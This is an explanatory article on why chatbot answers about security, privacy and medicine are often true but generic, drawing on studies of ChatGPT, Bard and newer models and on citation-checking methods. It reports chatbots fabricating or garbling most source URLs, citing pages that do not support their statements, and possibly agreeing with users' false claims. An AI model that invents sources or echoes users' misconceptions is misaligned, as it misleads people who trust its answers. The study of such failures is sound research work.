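# Generic and Specific Answers in Chatbot Advice on Specialist Topics

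## What makes an answer generic

A generic answer is true and on topic but does not settle the question. Chatbots often give such answers on specialist subjects such as computer security and medicine. The failure is easiest to see when the question has a short, uncontroversial answer, such as whether a VPN hides browsing history from family members who use the same computer.

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a device's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server run by the VPN provider. Browsing history is the list of visited pages that a browser keeps on the computer itself. A VPN does not affect that list, so the answer is no. In *Awareness, Adoption, and Misconceptions of Web Privacy Tools*, Story, Smullen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 500 people in the United States about five tools and included almost this question. Of the five, only private browsing (a browser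 window that saves no history) and Tor Browser, which erases its history automatically, hide browsing history from relatives who use the same computer. One participant nevertheless rated VPNs "very effective" and explained, "You have your own private network that others cannot get into." In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) later asked two chatbots about that belief.

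No chatbot wrote the four answers in the table below. They are inventions, meant to show how replies to the same question can differ.

| Kind | Invented answer | What the asker can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | No. The browser still stores its history on the computer, and a VPN does not change that. A private window keeps new visits out of the history. Delete the old entries yourself, and remember that downloads and bookmarks stay. | Not to rely on the VPN, and what to do instead |
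| Generic | A VPN encrypts your internet traffic and hides your IP address, the number that identifies your connection, from the websites you visit. | Nothing about the family |
| Partial | No, a VPN will not do that. Use a private window. | Not to rely on the VPN, and how to browse from now on, but not what to do about last week's history |
| False | Yes. A VPN makes your connection private, so nobody in the house can see which sites you visited. | To rely on the VPN, which leaves the history open to anyone who looks |

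The gaps in the partial answer matter in practice. According to *Common Myths about Private Browsing*, a help page from Firefox's developer, Mozilla, downloaded files and new bookmarks survive a private session. Firefox also suggests previously visited sites in a private window's address bar unless the user turns this off. Still, the asker learns from the partial answer, but not from the generic one, that the VPN is no help.

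### A test for deciding a claim

A generic answer is true and on topic but does not decide the claim the user asks about. A claim is a specific statement that can be true or false, in this case that a VPN hides browsing history from family members on the same computer. An answer decides the claim if, taken as true, it establishes that the claim is true or that it is false.

An answer fails the test if everything in it could be true whether or not the claim holds. The sentence about encryption does not decide the claim, because VPN software that encrypts traffic could either wipe the browser's history after each session or leave it alone. Software that wipes the history is plausible, since some VPN products bundle extra features such as ad blocking, as Story and colleagues point out. The specific answer rules out that possibility. The false answer also passes the test, because it would establish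 the claim if it were true. A good answer must therefore be true as well as decide the claim.

The result also depends on what the reader already knows. A network engineer who reads that a VPN encrypts traffic also knows that the history is stored on the disk, and can work out that the answer is no. The person who asked probably doesn't know where the history is stored. Expert raters have to set aside their own knowledge when they apply the test, or they will pass generic answers that only an expert could use.

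A sentence is generic only as a reply to a particular question. Mozilla's *The difference between a VPN and a web proxy* explains that a VPN encrypts traffic so that nobody on the local network can decipher it. That would have answered the user's question if they had asked whether the relative who runs the home Wi-Fi can read their traffic. The phrase "browsing history" makes this dependence on the question easy to miss. On its VPN product page, Mozilla writes that private windows and VPNs both "hide browsing history", then explains that a private window stops the history from collecting on the device, while a VPN stops people with access to the internet connection from observing it. A chatbot that repeated only that both hide browsing history would mislead this user, even though the page it drew on is accurate.

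Checking each sentence for truth cannot detect a generic answer. The usual automatic method splits an answer into single statements and looks for outside evidence for each. If the evidence supports S of T statements, the answer's precision is S/T. The generic answer in the table contains two statements, both true, so it scores 2/2. The specific answer also gets full marks. The method catches the false answer but cannot rank the other three, because it never compares an answer with the question.

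*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a comparison of five methods for training models to be more accurate. It calls true statements that do not address the prompt "filler claims". For the methods that produced long answers, removing credit for irrelevant statements lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of fact-seeking requests. These drops are upper limits, because the language model that did the filtering was right about only 55% of the statements it removed. Even a perfect filter of this kind might keep the encryption sentence, since both it and the question are about VPNs and privacy.

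People reason in the same way. Story and colleagues collected 501 explanations that participants gave for wrong ratings, and 184 cited something true about the tool. One participant thought that because private browsing does not keep a history, it would hide visited sites from an employer who runs the Wi-Fi. This participant answered a question about the network with a true fact about the computer, which is the reverse of the VPN mistake.

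### Failures that resemble it

Inventing facts is close to the opposite of giving a generic answer. The philosopher Paul Grice described rules that cooperative speakers follow, including Quality (assert only what you know) and Quantity (be as informative as the conversation requires). *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) applies these two rules to language models. A speaker who is unsure where in Australia the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can truthfully say "Australia" instead of "Victoria". The models tested, from the small and now old Pythia family, strongly preferred specific completions even for made-up people. Inventing a birthplace breaks the rule of Quality, while a generic answer follows that rule but breaks Quantity. A broader statement can be the honest choice when the detail is unknown, but it leaves the question open, and the asker is better off being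 told that.

A refusal makes it obvious that the user has no answer and can look elsewhere, but a generic answer does not. People expect a reply to address their question, so someone who asks whether they are protected from family members and reads about encryption may well take it as a yes. *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a page by security researchers at New York University, similarly warns that generic security advice can sound reassuring and miss the actual threat.

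An answer's stance is whether it affirms a claim, denies it, partly affirms it or takes no position. A noncommittal answer openly takes no position. Stance is separate from how specific an answer is, as two replies to the claim that a VPN keeps browsing history off the computer show. "Yes, because a VPN encrypts your traffic" takes a firm stance but supports it with generic information, and the answer is false even though the reason is true. "I can't say for certain, but the browser keeps its history on the computer whether or not the VPN is on" sounds noncommittal but includes the fact that settles the claim.

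Finally, some general answers are right because the question was general. The encryption sentence is a good reply to someone who asks what a VPN does. Graders need to allow for this. The grading instructions in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) accept some answers as correct but vague, and tell the grader to judge from the question whether an exact answer is needed.

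### Relevance, support, completeness and specificity

Researchers who grade chatbot answers measure several qualities close to this one, and they do not all use the names in the same way.

An answer or source is relevant if it is about the topic of the question, so the encryption sentence is relevant to the VPN question. The rating guide in *Not What, But How* (2026) also requires a relevant response to address every aspect of the question, which the encryption sentence does not do.

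A cited source supports a statement if the source, read on its own, establishes that statement. GBV Learning Network's *Hide Your Visits*, a Canadian page for people who fear that someone is monitoring their computer, states that browsers such as Chrome and Safari keep a record of visited pages. This supports the claim that the browser stores its history, but not the claim that a VPN does not change that.

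Completeness is the share of the needed points that an answer covers. To measure it, someone first has to write a checklist, also called a rubric, which lists the points for one question. A checklist for the VPN question might have four:

1. A VPN does not hide the history.
2. The browser stores the history on the computer.
3. A private window keeps new visits out of it.
4. Old entries, downloads and bookmarks remain.

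The specific answer covers all four, the partial answer covers the first and third, and the generic answer covers none. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a related measure, factual recall, alongside precision. Recall measures how well an answer covers the facts that matter to the question, so a generic answer scores low on recall even when its precision is high.

A plain count gives every point the same weight, so it doesn't reflect which points matter most. In an example from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), two answers to a question about the number of planets get the same high precision and recall, although one leaves out "eight planets" and the other leaves out "Venus is a planet". On the VPN checklist, an answer that omits the first point scores three out of four, and so does one that omits only the leftovers in the fourth.

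An answer is specific to the extent that it states details that decide the question in this case. In medicine, such a detail might be a dose or an exception for pregnancy; in the VPN question, it is where the history is stored. Adding that the VPN uses the AES-256 cipher makes the generic answer more technical but no more useful to this asker. An answer can also be fully specific and still false, like the false answer in the table. *SCORE* (2026), a method for scoring answers about hazards, addresses this by counting a detail, such as the location or intensity, only if the answer states it and the source material confirms it.

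Expert reading is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. The judge's instructions are often short. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses several wordings of one instruction, which is to answer only yes or no to whether a response is specific to the conversation rather than generic. A judge could reasonably say yes to "Since you share the computer with your family, it is worth knowing that a VPN encrypts your traffic", because the sentence mentions the user's circumstances, even though its claim about VPNs is still general.

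### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

Whether an answer is generic is a judgement, and two careful people can differ. Researchers therefore have two raters label the same answers and report how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters the raters, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect by chance. Suppose that two security experts each label 100 answers to questions like the VPN one.

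| | Expert B: generic | Expert B: decides the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: generic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Expert A: decides the claim | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers, so observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Expert A labels 50% of the answers "generic" and Expert B labels 60% "generic". If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "generic" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the answers and "decides the claim" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement pₑ is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to full agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, 1 means full agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

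Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the raters disagree no more often. If the 20 disagreements stay the same but the experts agree on "generic" for only 5 answers and on "decides the claim" for 75, raw agreement is still 80%. Expert A now labels 10 answers "generic" and Expert B labels 20, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and kappa drops to 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. No single kappa value marks the point where agreement is good enough, and kappas from studies with very different mixes of answers are hard to compare.

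Percent agreement and kappa also differ widely in real data. When two of the researchers in the study by Amatya and colleagues checked 300 statements for factual support, they agreed on 78%, but kappa was only 0.50. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56%. For the relevance labels, the model judge matched the two researchers' consensus on 86% of statements, with a kappa of 0.62. Srinivas and colleagues found that their model judge agreed with human annotators on 87.4% of specificity labels. Comparing this with the 86% means little without knowing how many of the labels were "specific". If the judge and the annotators each used that label nine times in ten, chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

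## How a 2023 study sorted sources into generic, partial and false

Chen and colleagues, computer scientists at Purdue University, tested whether chatbots correct mistaken beliefs about security and privacy. In March 2023 they put 122 false claims to ChatGPT and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and recorded whether each answer denied the claim. They also collected the web pages the chatbots cited and read some of those that came with wrong answers. The most common kind, which they labelled generic information, was a page on the right topic that did not address the claim. Newer models have replaced both chatbots, so the error rates are out of date. The page labels are still useful, though they do not all describe the same thing.

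### The claims and the two chatbots

To find beliefs the public really holds, the researchers searched Google Scholar for 14 security topics, pairing each with four phrases common in user studies, such as "mental model" and "folk model". The 56 searches led to about 400 papers and some 500 misconceptions. Removing duplicates left 122, all but one from work published between 2014 and 2023. The table gives a shortened example from each category.

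| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency and blockchain | 25 | Every transaction on the blockchain is anonymous |
| Smart devices and connected machines | 17 | In a smart home, only the devices I actively use can collect data about me |
| Law and regulation | 14 | A company that relies on consent to process personal data needs explicit consent |
| Malware and device security | 21 | A website can't harm my PC if I download nothing |
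| Privacy and anonymity tools | 25 | Employers can't track employees who use private mode |
| Web security and privacy | 20 | Websites that use HTTPS (an encrypted connection) are trustworthy |

Beliefs like the one about employers are common. UChicago News describes a user study in which many participants did not realise that an employer, an internet provider or the government could track what they did in private mode.

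To imitate an ordinary user, the researchers wrote "I've heard of this claim" before each claim and "Is it true?" after it. They sent these prompts to ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface, using gpt-3.5-turbo at its default settings. This version could not search the web. Bard could, but the researchers had no access to a programming interface for it, so they typed each prompt into its web page and deleted the history after every query. They had also tried three older chatbots on 50 of the claims. One answered a question about European privacy law with "I don't know, I don't work for the government", and the researchers dropped all three for lack of knowledge.

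Chen and colleagues date all of this to 14 and 15 March 2023, but Google didn't announce that it was opening Bard to the public until 21 March (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). The team either had early access or got the dates wrong. Either way, they tested a very early Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of Google's LaMDA model.

### Stances on the false claims

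Two of the researchers labelled each answer by its stance on the claim. They called a denial "negate" and a full affirmation "support". "Partially support" meant that the answer affirmed the claim to a limited degree without mentioning what was wrong with it. "Noncommittal" included statements of ignorance, and "unrelated" covered the few off-topic answers. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.80 at every check. Because every claim in the set was a misconception, the researchers counted only a denial as correct and only a full affirmation as an error.

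The researchers ran three experiments on stance. In the first, each chatbot answered each claim once. In the second, it answered the same wording four more times. In the third, it answered four paraphrases, which the researchers had picked by hand from the output of two paraphrasing tools. For the second and third experiments, they judged each claim on five answers, the original and the four new ones. They counted a chatbot as correct on a claim only if all five answers denied it, and as wrong if even one affirmed it.

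| Answers judged per claim | ChatGPT correct | ChatGPT error | Bard correct | Bard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.5% | 16.4% | 72.1% | 26.2% |
| Five, same wording | 58.2% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Five, different wordings | 45.9% | 33.6% | 47.5% | 39.3% |

For the remaining claims, no answer was a full affirmation, but at least one fell short of a denial. In the first experiment, the chatbots differed mainly in how many claims fell into this group. ChatGPT denied 86 claims and Bard denied 88, but ChatGPT was noncommittal on 12 and Bard on 2. ChatGPT made 12 fewer errors mostly because of this difference.

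The error rate could not fall from the first row to the second, because a claim that was wrong on the first answer still counted as wrong whatever the later answers were. If ChatGPT's errors had been independent, with a 16.4% chance of one in each answer, five answers would have included an error on 1 − 0.836⁵, or 59%, of the claims. The actual figure was 27.0%, so the errors clustered on particular claims. Bard's errors clustered even more, with an actual figure of 30.3% compared with the 78% expected if they were independent. A user who doubted a wrong answer and asked again would often have got the same wrong answer.

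The second and third rows are easier to compare because both rest on five answers. Rewording raised the number of claims with an error from 33 to 41 for ChatGPT and from 37 to 48 for Bard. It also lowered the share of claims on which each chatbot kept a single stance, from 70.5% to 54.9% for ChatGPT and from 85.2% to 55.7% for Bard. The average error rate for reworded claims was about 36.5%, the figure Chen and colleagues used in their conference slides. Their later summary gives 30.95%, which does not fit the separate rates for the two chatbots.

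Law was the weakest category. When asked to answer the same wording five times, ChatGPT affirmed 7 of the 14 legal claims at least once, and Bard affirmed 6. The researchers suspect that legal terms need more context than the prompt gave, because both chatbots confused "explicit" consent with "unambiguous" consent. But with only 14 claims, each one changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

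These labels record only stance, so the study gives no figure for how many chatbot answers were generic. The labels also don't show whether an answer was confusing. In the second experiment, 18 of ChatGPT's 610 answers and 6 of Bard's began with "Yes, it is true" and then refuted the claim. When asked whether people have an absolute right to be forgotten under European law, ChatGPT began this way and only later added that the right is not absolute. The researchers labelled these answers as denials because they judged the whole text, but a hurried reader might have read only the "yes".

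### From a web address to a page label

In the fourth experiment, the researchers followed the repeated queries by asking, "Can you provide the URLs of your source?" ChatGPT supplied 946 URLs for 108 of the claims, nearly nine per claim, and none for the other 14. Bard refused every time, but it sometimes added a list of sources to its original answer. The researchers gathered 66 URLs for 29 claims from these lists. None of those claims was about blockchain or smart devices.

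The researchers first checked whether each address led to a page. A short program requested the page and, if that failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If either attempt worked, the address counted as valid. Of Bard's 66 addresses, 52 (78.8%) were valid. For ChatGPT, about 306 (32.3%) were valid, which means it had made up or garbled most of the rest.

They then checked whether the page at each valid address covered the area of security that the claim was about. A page was relevant if it gave security or privacy information on that area, as a page about VPNs did for a VPN claim. It was marginally relevant if it was about security but not that area, and irrelevant if it had nothing to do with security. Of ChatGPT's pages, 81.7% were relevant, 5.9% marginally relevant and 12.4% irrelevant. For Bard, the figures were 55.8%, 26.9% and 17.3%. ChatGPT's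 addresses were far less likely to exist than Bard's, but those that did exist more often led to relevant pages.

The researchers didn't read the pages to see how they related to the claim until the last step, and then only for wrong answers. They read all 20 valid pages for Bard's wrong answers and a sample of the roughly 109 for ChatGPT's.

| Label | What the researchers found | ChatGPT | Bard |
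|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The page is on the right domain but has no direct statement about the claim | 54.8% | 35% |
| Partial | The page has the correct information, but the answer goes against it | 23.8% | 25% |
| False | The page itself is wrong about the claim | 9.5% | 10% |
| Off the domain | The page is marginally relevant or irrelevant | 11.9% | 30% |

The paper describes ChatGPT's sample as one third of the pages, or about 36, but gives no exact count. ChatGPT's figure of 54.8% is impossible with 36 pages, since 19 pages would be 52.8% and 20 would be 55.6%. All four of ChatGPT's percentages fit a sample of 42, as 23, 10, 4 and 5 pages. Bard's fit a sample of 20, as 7, 5, 2 and 6 pages.

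With so few pages, the shares are rough. If ChatGPT's sample was 42 pages, the 95% interval for its generic share runs from about 40% to 69%. Bard's runs from about 18% to 57%. The ranges overlap so much that the difference between the chatbots could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat every page as an independent draw, but the chatbots often gave several pages for the same claim. Chen and colleagues report a kappa for the stance labels but not for the page labels, so it is unclear how often two readers would have agreed that a page was generic.

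### The GDPR, blockchain and private-mode pages

The researchers print six examples of pages that came with wrong answers. Two concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In one, ChatGPT agreed that companies always need parental consent to collect children's personal data, and gave a TermsFeed page on legal requirements for children's gaming apps. In their slides, Chen and colleagues reduce the page's message to "Parental consent is necessary when collecting children's personal data" and mark it false. The law firm Fieldfisher explains in *What you think you know about the GDPR*, a list of common errors about the law, that a company needs parental consent only if consent is its legal ground for using the data. It may have another ground, such as a legal obligation.

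The other GDPR example concerns data portability, a person's right to receive their data in a form that they can take to another service. Bard agreed that every business would be subject to the new portability rules, and cited the text of Article 20 of the regulation. As Fieldfisher points out, the article limits the duty to data that a business processes on the basis of consent or a contract. The source therefore contradicted Bard's answer, and the researchers labelled this case partial information.

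A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with copies on many computers. ChatGPT affirmed the claim that nobody can change a block of data once it exists, and cited a page by IBM. The researchers labelled the page false because it does not mention that the record can change under certain circumstances. IBM's *What is blockchain?* still includes the statement that "No participant can change or tamper with a transaction" once it is in the shared ledger. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, more carefully describes blockchains as "tamper evident and tamper resistant", meaning that changing the record is possible but difficult, and leaves traces.

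In both of the "false" examples, the researchers object that the page leaves out exceptions. Whether that makes a page false or only incomplete depends on how literally one reads a general statement. "No participant" could mean that no single participant can change the record, which is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody ever can. The sentence about parental consent may be sound advice for game developers who rely on consent anyway. Only about six pages across both chatbots are labelled false, so the shares would change considerably if a second reader judged two or three of them less harshly.

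In the private-mode example, the cited page contains the correct answer but is easy to misread. The claim was that bookmarks saved in private mode disappear because the mode deletes all local, temporary data. ChatGPT agreed and cited a Firefox help page. Chen and colleagues found a clear statement there that new bookmarks stay, and labelled the case partial. The current version, Mozilla's *Private Browsing*, has the same statement in a note partway down. But its opening sentence says that private browsing "leaves no trace after you end the session", and someone who read only that far could easily believe the claim.

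In the remaining two examples, the page did not address the claim. The source for the VPN claim was a page about online casinos and IP addresses. It described what VPN encryption can do but not whether relatives could see the browser history, so the researchers labelled it generic. The source for the claim that the government needs a warrant to see private-mode browsing was a page on immigration rights, which they labelled irrelevant.

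### What the labels describe

"Generic" and "false" describe a page, and a reader needs only the page and the claim to apply them. "Partial" describes how the chatbot used a page that contains the correct answer. The three labels therefore do not form a single scale of source quality. The pages labelled "partial" are the best in the table, because a user who opened the link could discover that the chatbot was wrong.

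"Partial" is also an odd word for these cases, because the answers were wrong. Bard affirmed a claim that Article 20 contradicts. "Partial" usually means correct but incomplete, like the short reply about the VPN that omits last week's history.

Sorting the pages only by what they establish about the false claim removes the mixture. The "partial" pages refute the claim, the "false" pages affirm it, and the generic and off-domain pages leave it undecided. The two chatbots then look almost the same. The page left the claim undecided in 28 of ChatGPT's 42 cases and 13 of Bard's 20, about two thirds for each, and refuted it in about a quarter. The generic share differs much more, at 54.8% for ChatGPT and 35% for Bard, because their undecided pages divide differently between the right domain and the wrong one.

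The study also uses "generic" in the earlier step, which makes that division less clear than it looks. The paper defines marginally relevant pages to include security advice that is "generic or unrelated to the misconception", and Chen and colleagues call this group "Generic S&P advice" (security and privacy) in their slides. A general page about passwords, offered for a VPN claim, is generic in this sense. In the last step, "generic" means a page about VPNs that does not settle the VPN claim. The 54.8% and 35% figures count only pages that are generic in this narrower sense. If marginally relevant pages were included, ChatGPT's share would be between 54.8% and 66.7%, and Bard's between 35% and 65%. The exact shares are unknown because the paper does not divide the off-domain pages any further.

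The paper's abstract divides the sources differently, combining marginally relevant and irrelevant pages as "unrelated sources". These made up 44.2% of the pages at Bard's valid addresses and 18.3% of those at ChatGPT's. The narrowly generic pages count as related because they passed the domain check. Of the pages that passed this check but accompanied wrong answers, 23 of 37 for ChatGPT and 7 of 14 for Bard did not settle the claim, though a check for topic alone would have accepted them.

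### Why generic pages cannot explain the errors

Chen and colleagues' results do not establish that the models lacked specialised training data or that the data was flawed. In their discussion, they take the generic pages as a sign of the first problem and the false pages as a sign of the second, and they lean towards the view that the chatbots went wrong because they relied on generic pages.

Nobody read the pages that came with correct answers. About 64% of ChatGPT's valid addresses and 62% of Bard's came with answers that were not errors. If half of those pages were generic too, a generic page would be very weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The published figures allow a comparison only by domain, and it gives no sign that off-topic pages went with errors. For Bard, 14 of the 20 pages behind wrong answers were on the right domain, against 15 of the other 32. For ChatGPT, 88% of the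 sampled pages behind wrong answers were on the right domain, against 82% of all its valid pages. The numbers are too small to show that wrong answers came with relevant pages more often, but a relevant page clearly did not guarantee a right answer.

The order of events is a bigger problem for ChatGPT, which could not open web pages and gave addresses only when the researchers asked for them after it had answered. Some of the pages may have been in its training data, but a list written afterwards does not record what shaped the answer. Two thirds of the addresses led nowhere, which suggests that it was mostly making up plausible ones. It affirmed the claim about bookmarks without reading the Firefox page that it later named, so it cannot simply have overlooked the note there.

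Bard could search the web and gave sources with its answers, but those lists were not meant to show everything it had used. Search Engine Land's *Google explains why Bard rarely lists citations and links to content creators*, from March 2023, reproduces Google's explanation that Bard cited a page if it quoted from it "at length". Bard's successor, Gemini, has a looser rule, and its links may include content "related to parts of" the response, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Newer tests of citations therefore have to check whether a page establishes the sentence beside it.

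To test the cause, researchers would have to control what the model reads. They could give the same model the same claims with a generic page, with a page that settles the claim and with no page, and then compare the error rates. Chen and colleagues did not attempt this. Their results do show that a user who got a wrong answer and opened one of the working links would have found the correction on roughly one page in four, and nothing that settled the matter on most of the others.

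### Whether every claim is false as worded

The error rates are based on the assumption that a denial is always the right answer, which is true only if each claim is false exactly as the researchers worded it. Most of the printed examples are clearly false as worded, but a few are debatable.

The GDPR claims are the easiest to check, because Fieldfisher's list includes five of them in nearly the same words. The firm rejects four outright and marks the fifth "WRONG(ISH)". The fifth claim is that the law treats pseudonymised data, which has codes in place of names or other direct identifiers, exactly like any other personal data. The law does apply to such data but seems to relax some duties. For example, a company might not have to report a breach if the stolen data was securely coded. "Mostly true, with some exceptions" would therefore be a reasonable answer, but under the study's rules an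 answer that partly affirmed the claim would not count as correct, and a plain yes would count as an error.

The claim that Tor Browser is a browser "for the dark web and file sharing" has a similar problem. Tor hides a user's location and lets them visit sites that ordinary browsers cannot reach. ChatGPT replied that the matter could be subjective but that people often use Tor to reach the dark web. The second part is true, and the answer's main fault is that it leaves out Tor's ordinary uses. Another claim is that people most commonly download malware through file-sharing sites. Whether that is false depends on the year and on how one counts. Each debatable claim accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the error rate, so a handful would not overturn the results, though they would matter more in the small legal category.

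Chen and colleagues name three limits of their study. They could include only misconceptions that other researchers had already published, they asked only in English, and they used only one prompt. They suspect the chatbots would do worse on misconceptions that nobody has written about.

The set also contains no true claims, so a chatbot that answered "No, that is a myth" to everything would score 100%. One that tended to agree with users would score badly even if it knew the facts. Including true statements about the same tools, such as that a VPN hides the sites a person visits from their internet provider, would have shown how many of the errors came from ignorance and how many from a tendency to agree.

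## Sources that are on the topic but do not support the claim

Chatbots that search the web often attach links to particular sentences, so a reader can check whether each linked page supports its sentence. Chen and colleagues compared pages with the user's claim, but newer studies compare each page with the sentence that cites it. Many pages exist and are on the right topic but do not support the sentences that cite them.

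### How researchers check a citation

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure to check the citations of deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with links. A program splits the report into sentences, pairs each sentence with the pages it cites, and downloads the pages. The first check is whether the link works. In the second, a model judge decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. In the third, a judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with those on the page. A page fails the third check if it contradicts the facts or does not mention them.

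The program also has to assign each link to particular sentences. In this study, a link at the end of a passage counts for every earlier sentence that has no link of its own. If only the last sentence came from the linked page, the others will probably fail the check for support.

Pages can fail to support a sentence in several ways. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which deals with citations in scientific papers, uses six classes:

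- Unrelated: the source is on a different topic.
- Peripheral: the source is on a related topic but does not state or discuss the claim.
- Misreported: the source discusses the claim, but the citing text gets a value or an interpretation wrong.
- Contradicted: the source states the opposite.
- Partially supported: the citing text goes further than the source, for instance by generalising too broadly.
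- Accurate: the citing text matches the source in scope and strength.

A peripheral source is similar to what Chen and colleagues called a generic page, but it is judged against the sentence that cites it rather than the user's question. Most studies group peripheral sources with other classes, so they rarely report their exact share.

### Citation recall and precision

Two scores summarise the results of such checks:

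citation recall = statements that their cited pages fully support / all statements that need a source

citation precision = citations whose page supports the statement / all citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate four early search chatbots this way. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of only 58.7%, so most of its links were good, but many of its statements lacked enough support.

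Later studies automated the rating. As Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *CiteEval*, the usual method uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another. For each statement, the model reads all the cited pages together and returns 1 if the statement follows from them and 0 if not. Recall is the average of these values. For precision, the model also tests each page separately.

The invented answer below responds to the question about a VPN and the family computer. All the links work.

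| Statement | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A VPN does not hide your history from people who share the computer. | A VPN company's explanation of encryption | No, the page does not mention the history |
| 2. The browser keeps a list of the pages you visit. | A browser's help page on history | Yes |
| 3. A private window keeps new visits off that list. | A browser's help page on private windows; a library's guide to private browsing | Yes, both do |
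| 4. Downloaded files stay on the computer. | None | No page to check |

The cited pages support two of the four statements, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the four citations support their statement, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. A check for topic alone would pass all four citations. The missing link in the last row lowers recall but not precision.

The unsupported first statement is true and is the only one that directly answers the question, but neither score gives it extra weight. Its link leads to a page about encryption, so a reader cannot use it to confirm the answer.

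Recall also depends on which statements need a source. In Xu and colleagues' human-annotated sample, 87.0% of statements drew on the pages the system had retrieved. The rest repeated the user's question, followed from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. If a checker requires a link after a statement like "You are asking whether a VPN hides your history", the recall it calculates will be too low.

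### Guidelines without a reference

Readers cannot check whether a source supports a claim if the citation does not lead to a particular text. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, counted how often this happens. Hypospadias is a genital malformation in boys that can only be treated with surgery. In April 2025, the researchers asked the free web versions of five chatbots ten questions that families had chosen, and requested sources each time. Two reviewers then looked up the references.

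| Chatbot | References | Guideline without details | Fabricated | No reference | Partially verifiable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 34 (85%) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 2 (5%) | 3 (8%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 21 (64%) | 5 (15%) | 0 | 2 (6%) | 5 (15%) |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 10 (59%) | 4 (24%) | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 20 (51%) | 13 (33%) | 0 | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
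| OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 (100%) |

Answers in the class "guideline without details" (the researchers call it "guideline-based, nonspecific") name a guideline but give no bibliographic details. Such a reference sounds authoritative, but a parent would not know which document to open or where to look in it. This was the largest class for every chatbot except OpenEvidence, a medical search tool.

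Before they resolved their disagreements, the reviewers agreed on 80.9% of the references, with a kappa of 0.702. By these figures, they would have agreed on about 36% by chance. The kappa was calculated from 157 references, although the counts in the table add up to 176.

The classes show whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the answer. All of OpenEvidence's references were real, but both the 23 clinical experts and the 36 caregivers who compared the answers ranked it last. In a separate safety review by eight clinicians, it received 39 of the 78 warnings, including five of the nine severe ones. Gemini ranked first and received two mild warnings. These results show that a chatbot can give poor advice even when all its references are real, but five chatbots and ten questions are too few to establish how references and advice are related in general.

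### Working links without support

Invented links have become rare in many systems, so most failures now involve pages that exist. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence | On topic without support, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
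| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

The last column is not in the paper but was calculated by subtraction. It gives the minimum share of citations that led to an on-topic page that did not support the sentence, which is the share if every supporting page was also on topic. For the 11 proprietary models in the study, this minimum ranges from 19% to 49%. Newer models have since replaced these, but a newer version does not always score higher on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below Opus 4.5.

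The rule for assigning links probably makes the support figures too low, and a limit on how much text the judges read may lower them further. The judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that judging only the opening text of a source raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

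When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited pages that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked, and more than 92% of the pages were still on topic.

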